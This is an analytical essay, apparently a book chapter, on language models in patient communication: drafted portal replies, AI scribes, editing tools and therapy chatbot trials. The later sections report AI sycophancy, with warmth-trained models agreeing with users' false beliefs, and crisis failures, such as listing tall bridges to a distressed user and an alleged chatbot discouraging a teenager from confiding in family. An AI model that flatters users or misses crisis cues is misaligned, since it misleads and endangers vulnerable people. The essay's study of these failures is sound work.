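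The greater limitation is that the Boston study had no comparison group. Every patient used AMIE, so nobody knows how the same visits would have gone without it. Patients might have arrived just as well prepared if a nurse had called them, or if they had spent the same time writing down their symptoms. Clinicians who said they built rapport faster were comparing these visits with their memory of others. The study also did not measure whether patients told AMIE things they would have kept from a doctor, or the reverse, and it cannot show whether anyone's health improved.

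Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that the study cannot measure AMIE's benefit over ordinary care, and they plan larger studies with controlled comparisons. In October, Google announced the study under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). To find out whether AMIE improves these relationships, researchers would have to assign some patients to see their doctor without it, then ask both groups whether they were able to say what they came to say.

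## Language models that help clinicians write and respond

A language model can also draft messages and notes for a clinician to correct and sign. This seems to preserve what Kreitmair and Halpern want to protect, since a person who knows the patient still decides what to tell him and is responsible for it. Whether it does so in practice depends on how closely the clinician reads the draft and what she does with any time it saves her.

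### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Hospitals want drafted replies because patients send them so many messages. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients' messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, and that office visits also rose.

Suppose the driver writes that his new tablets upset his stomach. Software in the clinic's record system passes his message to a language model, often with a summary of his chart, and the model drafts a reply. His doctor sees the draft when she opens the message, and he receives nothing until she sends a reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a system that lets a doctor start from the draft, start from a blank page, or ignore the tool and reply as usual.

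Clinicians did not use most of the replies that language models drafted for them in early trials. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) describes a Stanford pilot in which 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that clinicians at NYU used 19.4%. The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so it gave clinicians more to look through. Replies went out 6.76% sooner when clinicians used a draft.

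In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) found higher uptake at one hospital, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept a substantial part of a draft wrote faster but took longer to act after reading the message, so the total time hardly changed.

*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), the largest deployment study, covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre. Patients waited 8.6% longer for replies after the centre introduced AI drafts in December 2024, but the wait was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. If clinicians used drafts for a fifth of replies, as they did at Stanford and NYU, their other replies must have become roughly 15% to 18% slower to produce the overall increase. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for easy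 messages that they would have answered quickly anyway, so 29.5% is probably an overestimate of the time a draft saves.

Drafts did not reduce evening work at Columbia either. Clinicians who used them for daytime questions about test results sent fewer replies after hours, but those who used them for messages that arrived in the evening sent more. An anxious patient may welcome an evening reply, but writing it adds to the doctor's work at home.

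Drafts also tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafting. Length may have helped ChatGPT impress raters in blinded experiments, but physicians at NYU preferred short drafts. Support staff there preferred more empathetic ones.

Clinicians who review AI drafts are also supposed to catch mistakes. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, some of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one addressed all of them. Even so, 90% called the drafts trustworthy. The sample was small and involved no real patients, but doctors with full inboxes may well read less carefully than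 study volunteers.

### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts of replies to patients with replies that clinicians had written independently, and estimated how much a clinician would have to edit the drafts to match. They did not measure editing time, and their hospital network does not use the models on live messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) goes further than the paper in saying that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves.

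They used two measures. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of her reply that the draft already contains. The best commercial set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies include, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. If her reply would have been ten sentences long, the draft supplies about four of them and she has to write the other six. But the draft itself runs to

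4.3 / 0.20 ≈ 21 sentences

so she also has to delete about 17. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two measures into a single score and conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. That would be a saving of time only if reading and deleting 17 sentences takes less time than writing four. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the Dartmouth release that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians have to edit less than 30% of them.

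Doctors answer the same message in different ways, so a draft can score low without being wrong. A draft that suits one doctor may need rewriting for another. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best model.

The drafts differed more systematically from clinicians' replies in the kinds of content they included. The table shows the share of replies with each kind. Three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers wrote the drafts, before and after training on what clinicians' replies contain.

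| Content | Clinicians | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Assessment of the problem | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The clinicians' 85% for empathy is probably higher than in ordinary practice, because many of these replies came from paid experts whom the researchers had asked to cover such themes. The difference in how often clinicians and models asked questions is more informative. Before training, the models almost always sympathised, and usually assessed the problem and proposed treatment without asking anything. In one example from the Dartmouth release, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug had constant nausea. The draft reply suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. The physician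 deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

A doctor who accepts the first draft ends the conversation when she should have asked the patient for more information. The omission is partly due to the prompt, since describing the themes in it raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 26%. A missing question is still hard to notice because it leaves no wrong sentence for her to correct.

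### Editing what the clinician has written

The doctor can also write the first draft and have the model revise it. She decides what to tell the patient, and the model changes only how she says it.

*From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested using language models to write or edit replies in 163 exchanges between physicians and patients who had had prostate cancer surgery. The physicians' replies averaged 66 words. In one example, a patient asked when he could ride a bicycle again, and the physician's answer was accurate but curt. A model that answered the patient directly was warmer but got medical details wrong, while a model that edited the physician's answer kept the advice and acknowledged the patient's concern.

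To check facts, Luo and colleagues had a language model split each text into separate medical statements and calculated two shares:

Fact-recall = original statements that survive the edit / all original statements

Fact-precision = statements in the edited reply that the original supports / all statements in the edited reply

If the driver's doctor makes five medical points and the edited reply keeps four and adds a new one, both scores are 4/5. Luo and colleagues report that editing significantly increased perceived empathy and preserved facts better than letting a model write the whole reply. Their first prompt occasionally produced errors and speculation, so they added explicit limits on what the model could change.

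The comparison favours editing in two ways. About 91% of the patients' questions needed information from the medical record, which a model given only the question doesn't have. A reply also loses fact-precision for any statement that isn't in the physician's reply, even a true and useful one. The researchers used a language model to judge empathy and checked its judgements against people's. The lead author works at Abridge, which sells AI documentation software to health systems.

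Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, also measured reading level. They used 50 questions and answers from US government health websites and 50 from an online service where physicians answer patients. Their main measure was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

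The human-written answers had reading grade levels between 11.5 and 12.5, about the end of secondary school. Answers that GPT-5 and Claude wrote from scratch scored as high as 16.9 to 17.6, or university level. Asking GPT-5 for empathy lowered its grade level by up to 6.9 points, and having models rephrase the human answers consistently made them easier to read. However, the readability formula gives lower grades to text with shorter sentences and words, whether or not a patient understands it. Cutting the average sentence from 25 words to 15 lowers the grade level by 3.9 points even if the medical terms stay the same.

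The rephrased answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with similarity scores of up to 0.93, where 1 means identical. Barone and colleagues warn that this measure can miss a wrong dose. Patients preferred the rephrased answers for clarity and emotional tone. No model beat the physicians on medical soundness, but simulated experts judged this, so the patients' preferences are stronger evidence.

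Neither experiment tested what happens when a doctor has overlooked something. If the driver mentions his father's leg in a message and his doctor answers only the question about tablets, an editing model that sees both texts can add a sentence about how frightening this must be. She may notice the remark about his father when she reads the edited version, in which case the software will have helped her to understand him. If she only skims it and misses the remark again, he will still think that she noticed.

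Language models could also suggest words to someone who is stuck. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) describes work by the Harvard psychologist Amit Goldenberg on cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how an upsetting event feels by interpreting it differently. Participants and GPT-4 wrote comforting reinterpretations of short accounts of everyday disappointments, such as a friend forgetting a promised birthday dinner. Participants rated GPT-4's reinterpretations as more effective, empathic and novel than about 80% of the human ones. GPT-4's advantage shrank once participants knew which reinterpretations came from AI, much as in the labelling experiments.

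Despite the article's title, the experiment involved neither caregivers nor patients. Goldenberg proposes that AI could suggest supportive language to volunteers on grief and addiction helplines, who sometimes freeze and end a call when the conversation becomes too dark. A suggestion that keeps the volunteer on the line could help even if its wording is ordinary. But a reinterpretation can come too early. Telling the driver that treatment has improved since his father's day may comfort him once he has talked about the amputation, but saying it earlier may stop him from talking about it.

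### Scribes and the time they save

AI scribes, such as DAX Copilot, draft the note of a consultation. In the 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol hoped that such tools would give doctors time to listen to patients again. Topol recognised that managers might take the time for themselves and urged doctors to resist. Sparrow and Hatherley think this hope neglects economics, because the people who pay for health care decide what happens to saved time. They expect health systems to fill it with more patients.

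Randomised trials suggest that AI scribes save clinicians a little time. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to use DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or write notes as usual. Over two months, time spent on notes fell 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX compared with usual practice, though the DAX result could be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, it cut the time spent on their notes by about a third (9.5/29.5 ≈ 32%).

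In another randomised trial, which involved 66 clinicians according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, scribes reduced documentation time by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians also felt less exhausted and less disengaged from other people, though their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. In the UCLA trial, exhaustion and burnout scores also improved with both products, but these were secondary results from surveys of physicians who knew whether they had a scribe. Lukac and colleagues say larger trials need to confirm them.

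AI scribes seem to relieve clinicians by more than the time saved would explain. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. Clinicians may also find listening less tiring when they don't have to remember everything for the note.

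#### Where the saved time goes

The best evidence on extra patients comes from a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five American institutions. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per day and saw 0.5 more patients a week. Over five clinic days they saved

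5 × 16 = 80 minutes

If a visit takes 20 minutes, an extra half visit used up 10 of the minutes saved, plus the time to write another note. TechTarget reports that clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes and saw one more patient a week, so the extra visit used a similar proportion of the time saved.

So far, extra visits have taken up only a small part of the time saved. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Sparrow and Hatherley's prediction, but it does not show that Topol was right, because the study did not establish what clinicians did with the rest. They did not spend significantly less time on records outside working hours. Employers may also raise their targets once they can rely on the time savings. In the burnout study, clinicians with a scribe agreed more readily that they could fit in extra patients if urgently needed,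 and a manager could interpret that as spare capacity.

Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, directly measured clinicians' attention to patients. Observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore, with and without a scribe. With the scribe, eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the consultation, and consultation length did not change significantly. In an 11-minute visit, that is about 50 more seconds in which a doctor might see a patient hesitate. Of 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe, 27 agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. However, the researchers did not survey patients after visits without the scribe, and the clinicians knew they were being watched.

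Scribes can therefore change a consultation without saving much time. This is a more modest version of Topol's hope, and it does not depend on managers' generosity. The randomised trials offer little evidence that patients notice. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says researchers still need to measure how scribes affect the quality and experience of care. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* registers an analysis of how patients in a trial of two scribes rated their doctors' communication, the outcome most relevant to this dispute.

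The time saved also depends on how much clinicians correct the drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Such light editing is a concern because physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Respiratory Therapy describes a Veterans Health Administration comparison in which notes from 11 AI scribes were consistently worse than clinicians' own.

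AI scribes sometimes keep a patient's own words, only for the clinician to remove them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that one common type of edit replaced a patient's expression with a medical term. Schwartz and Lanphier worry that a scribe might turn a missed bus into "non-compliance", a kind of translation doctors were making long before they had software.

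### Whether clinicians lose their own words

Every use described so far relieves clinicians of some writing. They may lose the ability to find their own words, as Inzlicht and colleagues suggest with their comparison to satellite navigation. Students may learn to produce smooth, rehearsed sympathy before they know how to talk to a frightened person.

Clinicians appear to rely on the software's wording. When clinicians in Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues' study made real use of a draft, about 86% of it ended up in the message they sent. They were therefore getting less practice at writing, which is a condition for losing the skill, but nobody tested how well they wrote without help. The deployments at Stanford, NYU and Columbia measured uptake, time and workload, which cannot show whether writing skill declined.

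However, Luo and colleagues cite research in which feedback from language models improved how health care trainees expressed empathy. A student who gets feedback on a reply they wrote is still practising, unlike one who only approves a finished draft. But the trainees may have learned only the rehearsed language that critics fear. To find out, researchers would have to test whether trainees also became better at noticing what patients leave unsaid.

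A hospital could directly test whether using a language model's drafts affects how well new doctors learn to understand patients. It could randomly assign them to work with or without drafts for a year, then have all of them answer messages and talk to patients unaided. Patients could judge whether the doctor had understood them. Experienced clinicians need a separate test because they can rely on habits they formed before using drafts.

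Writing can also help a clinician understand a patient, as it did for Charon with Ms Lambert. Few doctors write pages like Charon's, and most would gladly give up typing a routine note about a sore throat. But writing a note occasionally makes a doctor realise that she doesn't know why the patient came, and she could miss this if a language model wrote the note for her.

Seegmiller and colleagues suggest an alternative that would leave more of this work to the clinician. The software could offer a "nudge" about what the reply might need, such as a question about symptoms or a plan in case they get worse, instead of drafting the whole reply. The driver's doctor might see a reminder that he mentioned his father and that she has not responded to it. She would still have to decide what to say, but the software would have identified the omission for her.

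## Chatbots that offer emotional support or therapy

In psychotherapy the conversation is itself the treatment, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot about a blood test is using the conversation to get information. Many therapists believe that much of the benefit of therapy comes from the patient's relationship with the therapist. If a chatbot could treat depression as well as a therapist does, that would be strong evidence that it can sometimes substitute for a clinician.

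People have confided in chatbots for sixty years. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program for typed conversation. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a kind of psychotherapy in which the therapist mostly turns the patient's words into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, explains that the program searched each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the highest-ranking one. If a user complained about "everybody", ELIZA might reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program understood nothing, but users quickly became emotionally involved with it, which startled Weizenbaum.

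In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, and accepted that one might reach correct psychiatric judgements in some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book and saw no good objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this image of what people are would do great harm to human culture.

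Part of Weizenbaum's objection is a moral claim that no trial could refute, and it resembles Kreitmair's argument about recognition. Researchers could test his prediction about patients' self-image by asking patients how they see themselves before and after treatment. The main trials of therapy chatbots have measured symptoms instead, so they test McCarthy's condition but not Weizenbaum's prediction.

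### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a chatbot that uses a language model and draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test the thoughts that keep them anxious or depressed. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list.

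Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages overstate Therabot's effect because they measure users' change since the start of the trial, not how much more they improved than people on the waiting list. Depression often eases without treatment, and people tend to join trials when they feel worst.

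Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* also reports that users said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. This bond is part of what psychotherapists call the therapeutic alliance, which also includes agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. But the trial assigned nobody to a human therapist, so the comparison depends on how patients in other studies rated their therapists.

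Staff monitored Therabot's conversations during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over concerns about a user's safety, for example after someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

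### Why a human comparison decides the question

Patients who use a chatbot may improve more than patients on a waiting list because of the exercises, the daily check-ins, the expectation of getting better or the relationship with the chatbot. Patients can also get the exercises from a workbook and the daily check-ins from a diary. To find out whether a chatbot can replace a therapist, researchers have to compare patients who use the chatbot with patients who see a therapist.

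*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, describes an analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 participants. Chatbots slightly reduced depression (a standardised mean difference of 0.26) and anxiety (0.19). Most of the comparison groups were on waiting lists, read books or other information, or received no treatment. Two studies used treatment as usual, and none compared a chatbot directly with a therapist, although the summary describes the effect on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression in ten studies (d = 0.40), but essentially no effect on anxiety in eight.

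Some newer trials use a more demanding comparison that doesn't involve a therapist. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessment alone. This design can show whether a chatbot built for therapy helps more than a general one, though both could still be much less effective than a therapist.

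#### Student counsellors who posed as AI

In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 90 young adults in China, nearly all of them students, to a chatbot, a human counsellor or no treatment. The chatbot and counsellor groups had eight one-hour text sessions over four weeks. The counsellors were ten undergraduates with three months of training. The researchers told both groups that they were talking to AI, so any difference between them could not come from knowing that one listener was human.

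On a 21-point anxiety scale, scores fell by 3.6 points with the counsellors and 1.9 with the chatbot. Neither result was significantly better than no treatment when the researchers counted everyone they had assigned. Among the 87 people who finished, the counsellors did beat no treatment. Participants also felt that the counsellors had helped them more, rating the benefit at 63.7 on a scale from 15 to 75, compared with 54.0 for the chatbot. Using the average of the two groups' variances,

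d = (63.67 − 53.97) / √((7.41² + 12.31²)/2) ≈ 0.95

which gives about a 75% chance that a random person with a counsellor reported more benefit than a random person with the chatbot.

In interviews, participants called the chatbot convenient and said they worried less about privacy and stigma. They also found it formulaic and poor at grasping complicated feelings. Both criticisms are fair descriptions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the chatbot, which was already old when the trial took place in 2024. The result is now mostly of historical interest, but it still shows that people can feel more helped by a human than by a weak model, even when they don't know the helper is human.

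#### AI feedback in a Swedish online course

The second trial used newer models. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave 220 adults a nine-week online course. A human gave 88 of them written feedback on their exercises about once a week, and another 88 received feedback that an OpenAI model had drafted. The researchers told half of each feedback group the wrong source. The other 44 took the course without feedback, and 43 more people stayed on a waiting list.

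The table shows average scores on a 68-point social anxiety scale. Everyone started at about 40, and the final scores include only people who answered the last questionnaire.

| Treatment | People assigned | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Course with AI-drafted feedback | 88 | 28.2 |
| Course with human feedback | 88 | 24.2 |
| Course without feedback | 44 | 24.4 |
| Waiting list | 43 | 40.0 |

Using all the weekly answers as well as the last questionnaire, Hlynsson and colleagues estimated a gap of 1.15 points in favour of human feedback over AI feedback (d = 0.10), with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points in AI's favour to 5.91 in humans' favour. The gap appears to be four points on the last questionnaire alone, but barely half of the people in those two groups answered it.

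They had planned to call AI feedback "non-inferior", or no worse to a degree that matters, if they could rule out a disadvantage larger than 0.30 standard deviations:

0.30 × 11.07 ≈ 3.32 points

The interval extends to 5.91, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. A second analysis gave a 79% probability that the true gap was within 3.32 points either way, a 17% probability that AI was worse by more than that, and a 4% probability that it was better by more than that. The researchers had hoped to recruit 480 participants but stopped at 263, which left the trial with only a 50% to 60% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority.

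People who had no feedback improved about as much as those who had it, which makes the result harder to interpret. If a therapist's weekly message adds nothing measurable to this course, matching that message doesn't show that a model can do a therapist's work. The comparison with no feedback is shaky too, because only 20 of the 44 people in that group gave final answers. The five groups that took the course ended 13.6 points better off than the waiting list, a very large effect (d = 1.23). If Hlynsson and colleagues had compared only AI feedback with waiting, they could have credited the AI with a benefit that may have come from the course alone.

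The trial also tested AI under supervision. A licensed psychologist read every draft before it was sent and did not change any. The drafts may all have been good, but physicians who review AI drafts often miss errors.

Before treatment, 74% of the people screened for the trial thought feedback from a human would be more credible than feedback from AI. During treatment, neither the real source nor the stated one detectably affected symptoms or the therapeutic alliance. In other experiments, by contrast, readers rated messages lower when they believed AI had written them. Perhaps people care less about the author when a message concerns their own homework. Participants may also have doubted what the researchers told them, since those told "human" rated the source at 46.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human).

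The alliance may still matter. Patients who reported a stronger alliance had slightly lower anxiety in the next phase of the course, while lower anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance later. This is evidence against reverse causation, the main problem in studies of doctors' empathy. Hlynsson and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

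Neither trial compared a current chatbot, working alone, with an experienced therapist who talks with patients. A trial that did this would also need a group given good self-help material, to show that the therapist provides a benefit beyond self-help for the chatbot to match. Researchers should also examine closely how the chatbot and the therapist each adapt to the patient. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research that scored chatbot sessions with a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot displayed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. If that pattern holds, empathy ratings are a poor measure of therapy quality.

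### When warmth makes a model less accurate

Developers can make a chatbot sound warmer by training it on warm replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound like a close, supportive friend without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies. Before and after the training, they asked each model questions with checkable answers about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

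The warm models made more mistakes than the original models and were more prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. The table shows how much higher their error rates were.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a statement that the user feels sad | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
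| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compares original models with versions trained to be warmer. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says he thinks it is. The original model answers that it is a sphere, while the warm one expresses sympathy and tells him he is right. In a medical example, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer one may treat it as an interesting idea. The paper's headline figure is an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase for plain questions is 7.4 points, which would still turn 20 wrong answers in 100 into about 27.

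Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. The first is that kind people often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other, so warm language and agreement tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Training that strengthens one may therefore strengthen the other. The second is that the people who rate a model's replies during development may reward warmth even when the answer is wrong.

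#### Whether warmth is to blame

Retraining can make a model less accurate whatever the tone of the new material. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, which suggested that warmth had caused the drop in accuracy in the warm models.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. When they trained models on conversations from the same source without changing the tone, accuracy fell about as much as with warm versions, or more. A small Llama model lost nine points on a test of common misconceptions in both cases. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long, rambling training conversations and the short factual tests.

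The cold and neutral controls gave conflicting results, for at least two possible reasons. Cold replies are short and direct, like good test answers, so cold training may have hidden damage that shows up with neutral training. Shi and colleagues also used smaller models, which retraining may harm more easily.

Warmth is still partly to blame, according to their own results. In a further experiment, they trained models on examples that resembled the tests, which should reduce the mismatch. One version used warm replies throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm where users tend to push for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it otherwise gives.

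| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models. Matching the tone always did better than uniform warmth, but it is only a partial remedy. On a separate test of sycophancy, it reduced the share of answers in which the Llama model sided with the user from 96.3% to 90.4%.

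#### Comforting and challenging

Matching tone to topic also assumes that each message has one topic. Suppose the driver writes at night that he feels hopeless, that his father took his tablets and lost the leg anyway, and that he may as well stop taking his own. This message is both medical and emotional, so he needs a reply that acknowledges his fear and disputes his conclusion. A model that only comforts him may leave him believing that treatment is pointless, and a sycophantic one may agree that it is.

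CBT depends on this combination. A therapist takes a patient's fear of being laughed at seriously, then helps him test whether people really do laugh. Human clinicians can fail at this too, as Halpern's team did when they came to share the despair of the patient who refused dialysis. Their mistake resembles a model's sycophancy, but it came from emotion rather than training.

A reply can be kind without agreeing with the user, and software can tell kindness from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test with 50 pairs of replies to people who wanted advice or support. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other endorsed what the user had said. An automated judge correctly told the two replies apart in 48 of the 50 pairs. Developers could use such a judge to penalise unwarranted agreement without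 penalising warmth, although real replies will be less tidy than pairs written to a template. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but say it is an open question whether this would work.

### Users who are suicidal or delusional

A chatbot's agreement does the most harm when a user has lost touch with reality or wants to die. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025), which tested models with messages that a therapist would recognise as warning signs. In one, the user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges. Some models replied with sympathy about the job and a list of bridges. Each part of the reply was polite and accurate, but the models failed to connect the job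 loss with the question about bridges, and making such connections is the most basic part of understanding a story.

Those models are now out of date, and developers have since worked on the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 met the company's own standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also graded the results itself. It chose the conversations because they were hard, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

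Families have sued chatbot developers over the deaths of relatives. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot character. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, but the settlement does not establish that the chatbot caused his death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility.

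Transcripts in such cases can establish what a chatbot wrote, and that may be enough to show that a safeguard failed. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. In the same month as its test results, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was

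0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week

Among so many people at such risk, some will die whatever a chatbot writes, and others may survive partly because of something it wrote, but lawsuits reveal only the deaths. Even a higher death rate among heavy users would not prove that chatbots were the cause, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already becoming more ill. Researchers would need to follow similar people who did and did not use one and compare the outcomes.

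Researchers have hardly begun to measure how often chatbots harm people's mental health. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review that found 119 papers on these harms and listed 22 kinds. The reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows how often sycophancy, bias or invented information occurs or how it affects users. The same article describes a study in which physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to general medical questions and judged 5% of Claude's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. A similar study of replies to people in crisis would show how often chatbots give dangerous replies, but not how often people act on them.

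### People who have no therapist

For many users a therapist is not the alternative. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, says that for every available provider in the United States there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone, Dartmouth reports. Jacobson also says that nothing replaces in-person care. Guided online therapy stretches a therapist's time further, since Hlynsson and colleagues put the weekly feedback at about 20 minutes per patient. A therapist who did nothing else for 40 hours a week could support

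40 × 60 / 20 = 120 patients

which is still less than a tenth of 1,600. For the rest, the waiting list is the realistic comparison, and the Therabot trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot can be better than waiting.

This supports offering people some help, but it need not come from a chatbot. In the Swedish trial, people who worked through the course without feedback improved about as much as the others. A health service with little money might do as much good with a well-designed self-help course as with a chatbot, without the risk of a chatbot affirming a user's delusion. But a course helps only those who keep at it, and more than half of the people who took it without feedback did not answer the final questionnaire. A chatbot that got more people to continue would be useful even if its advice were no better than the course's.

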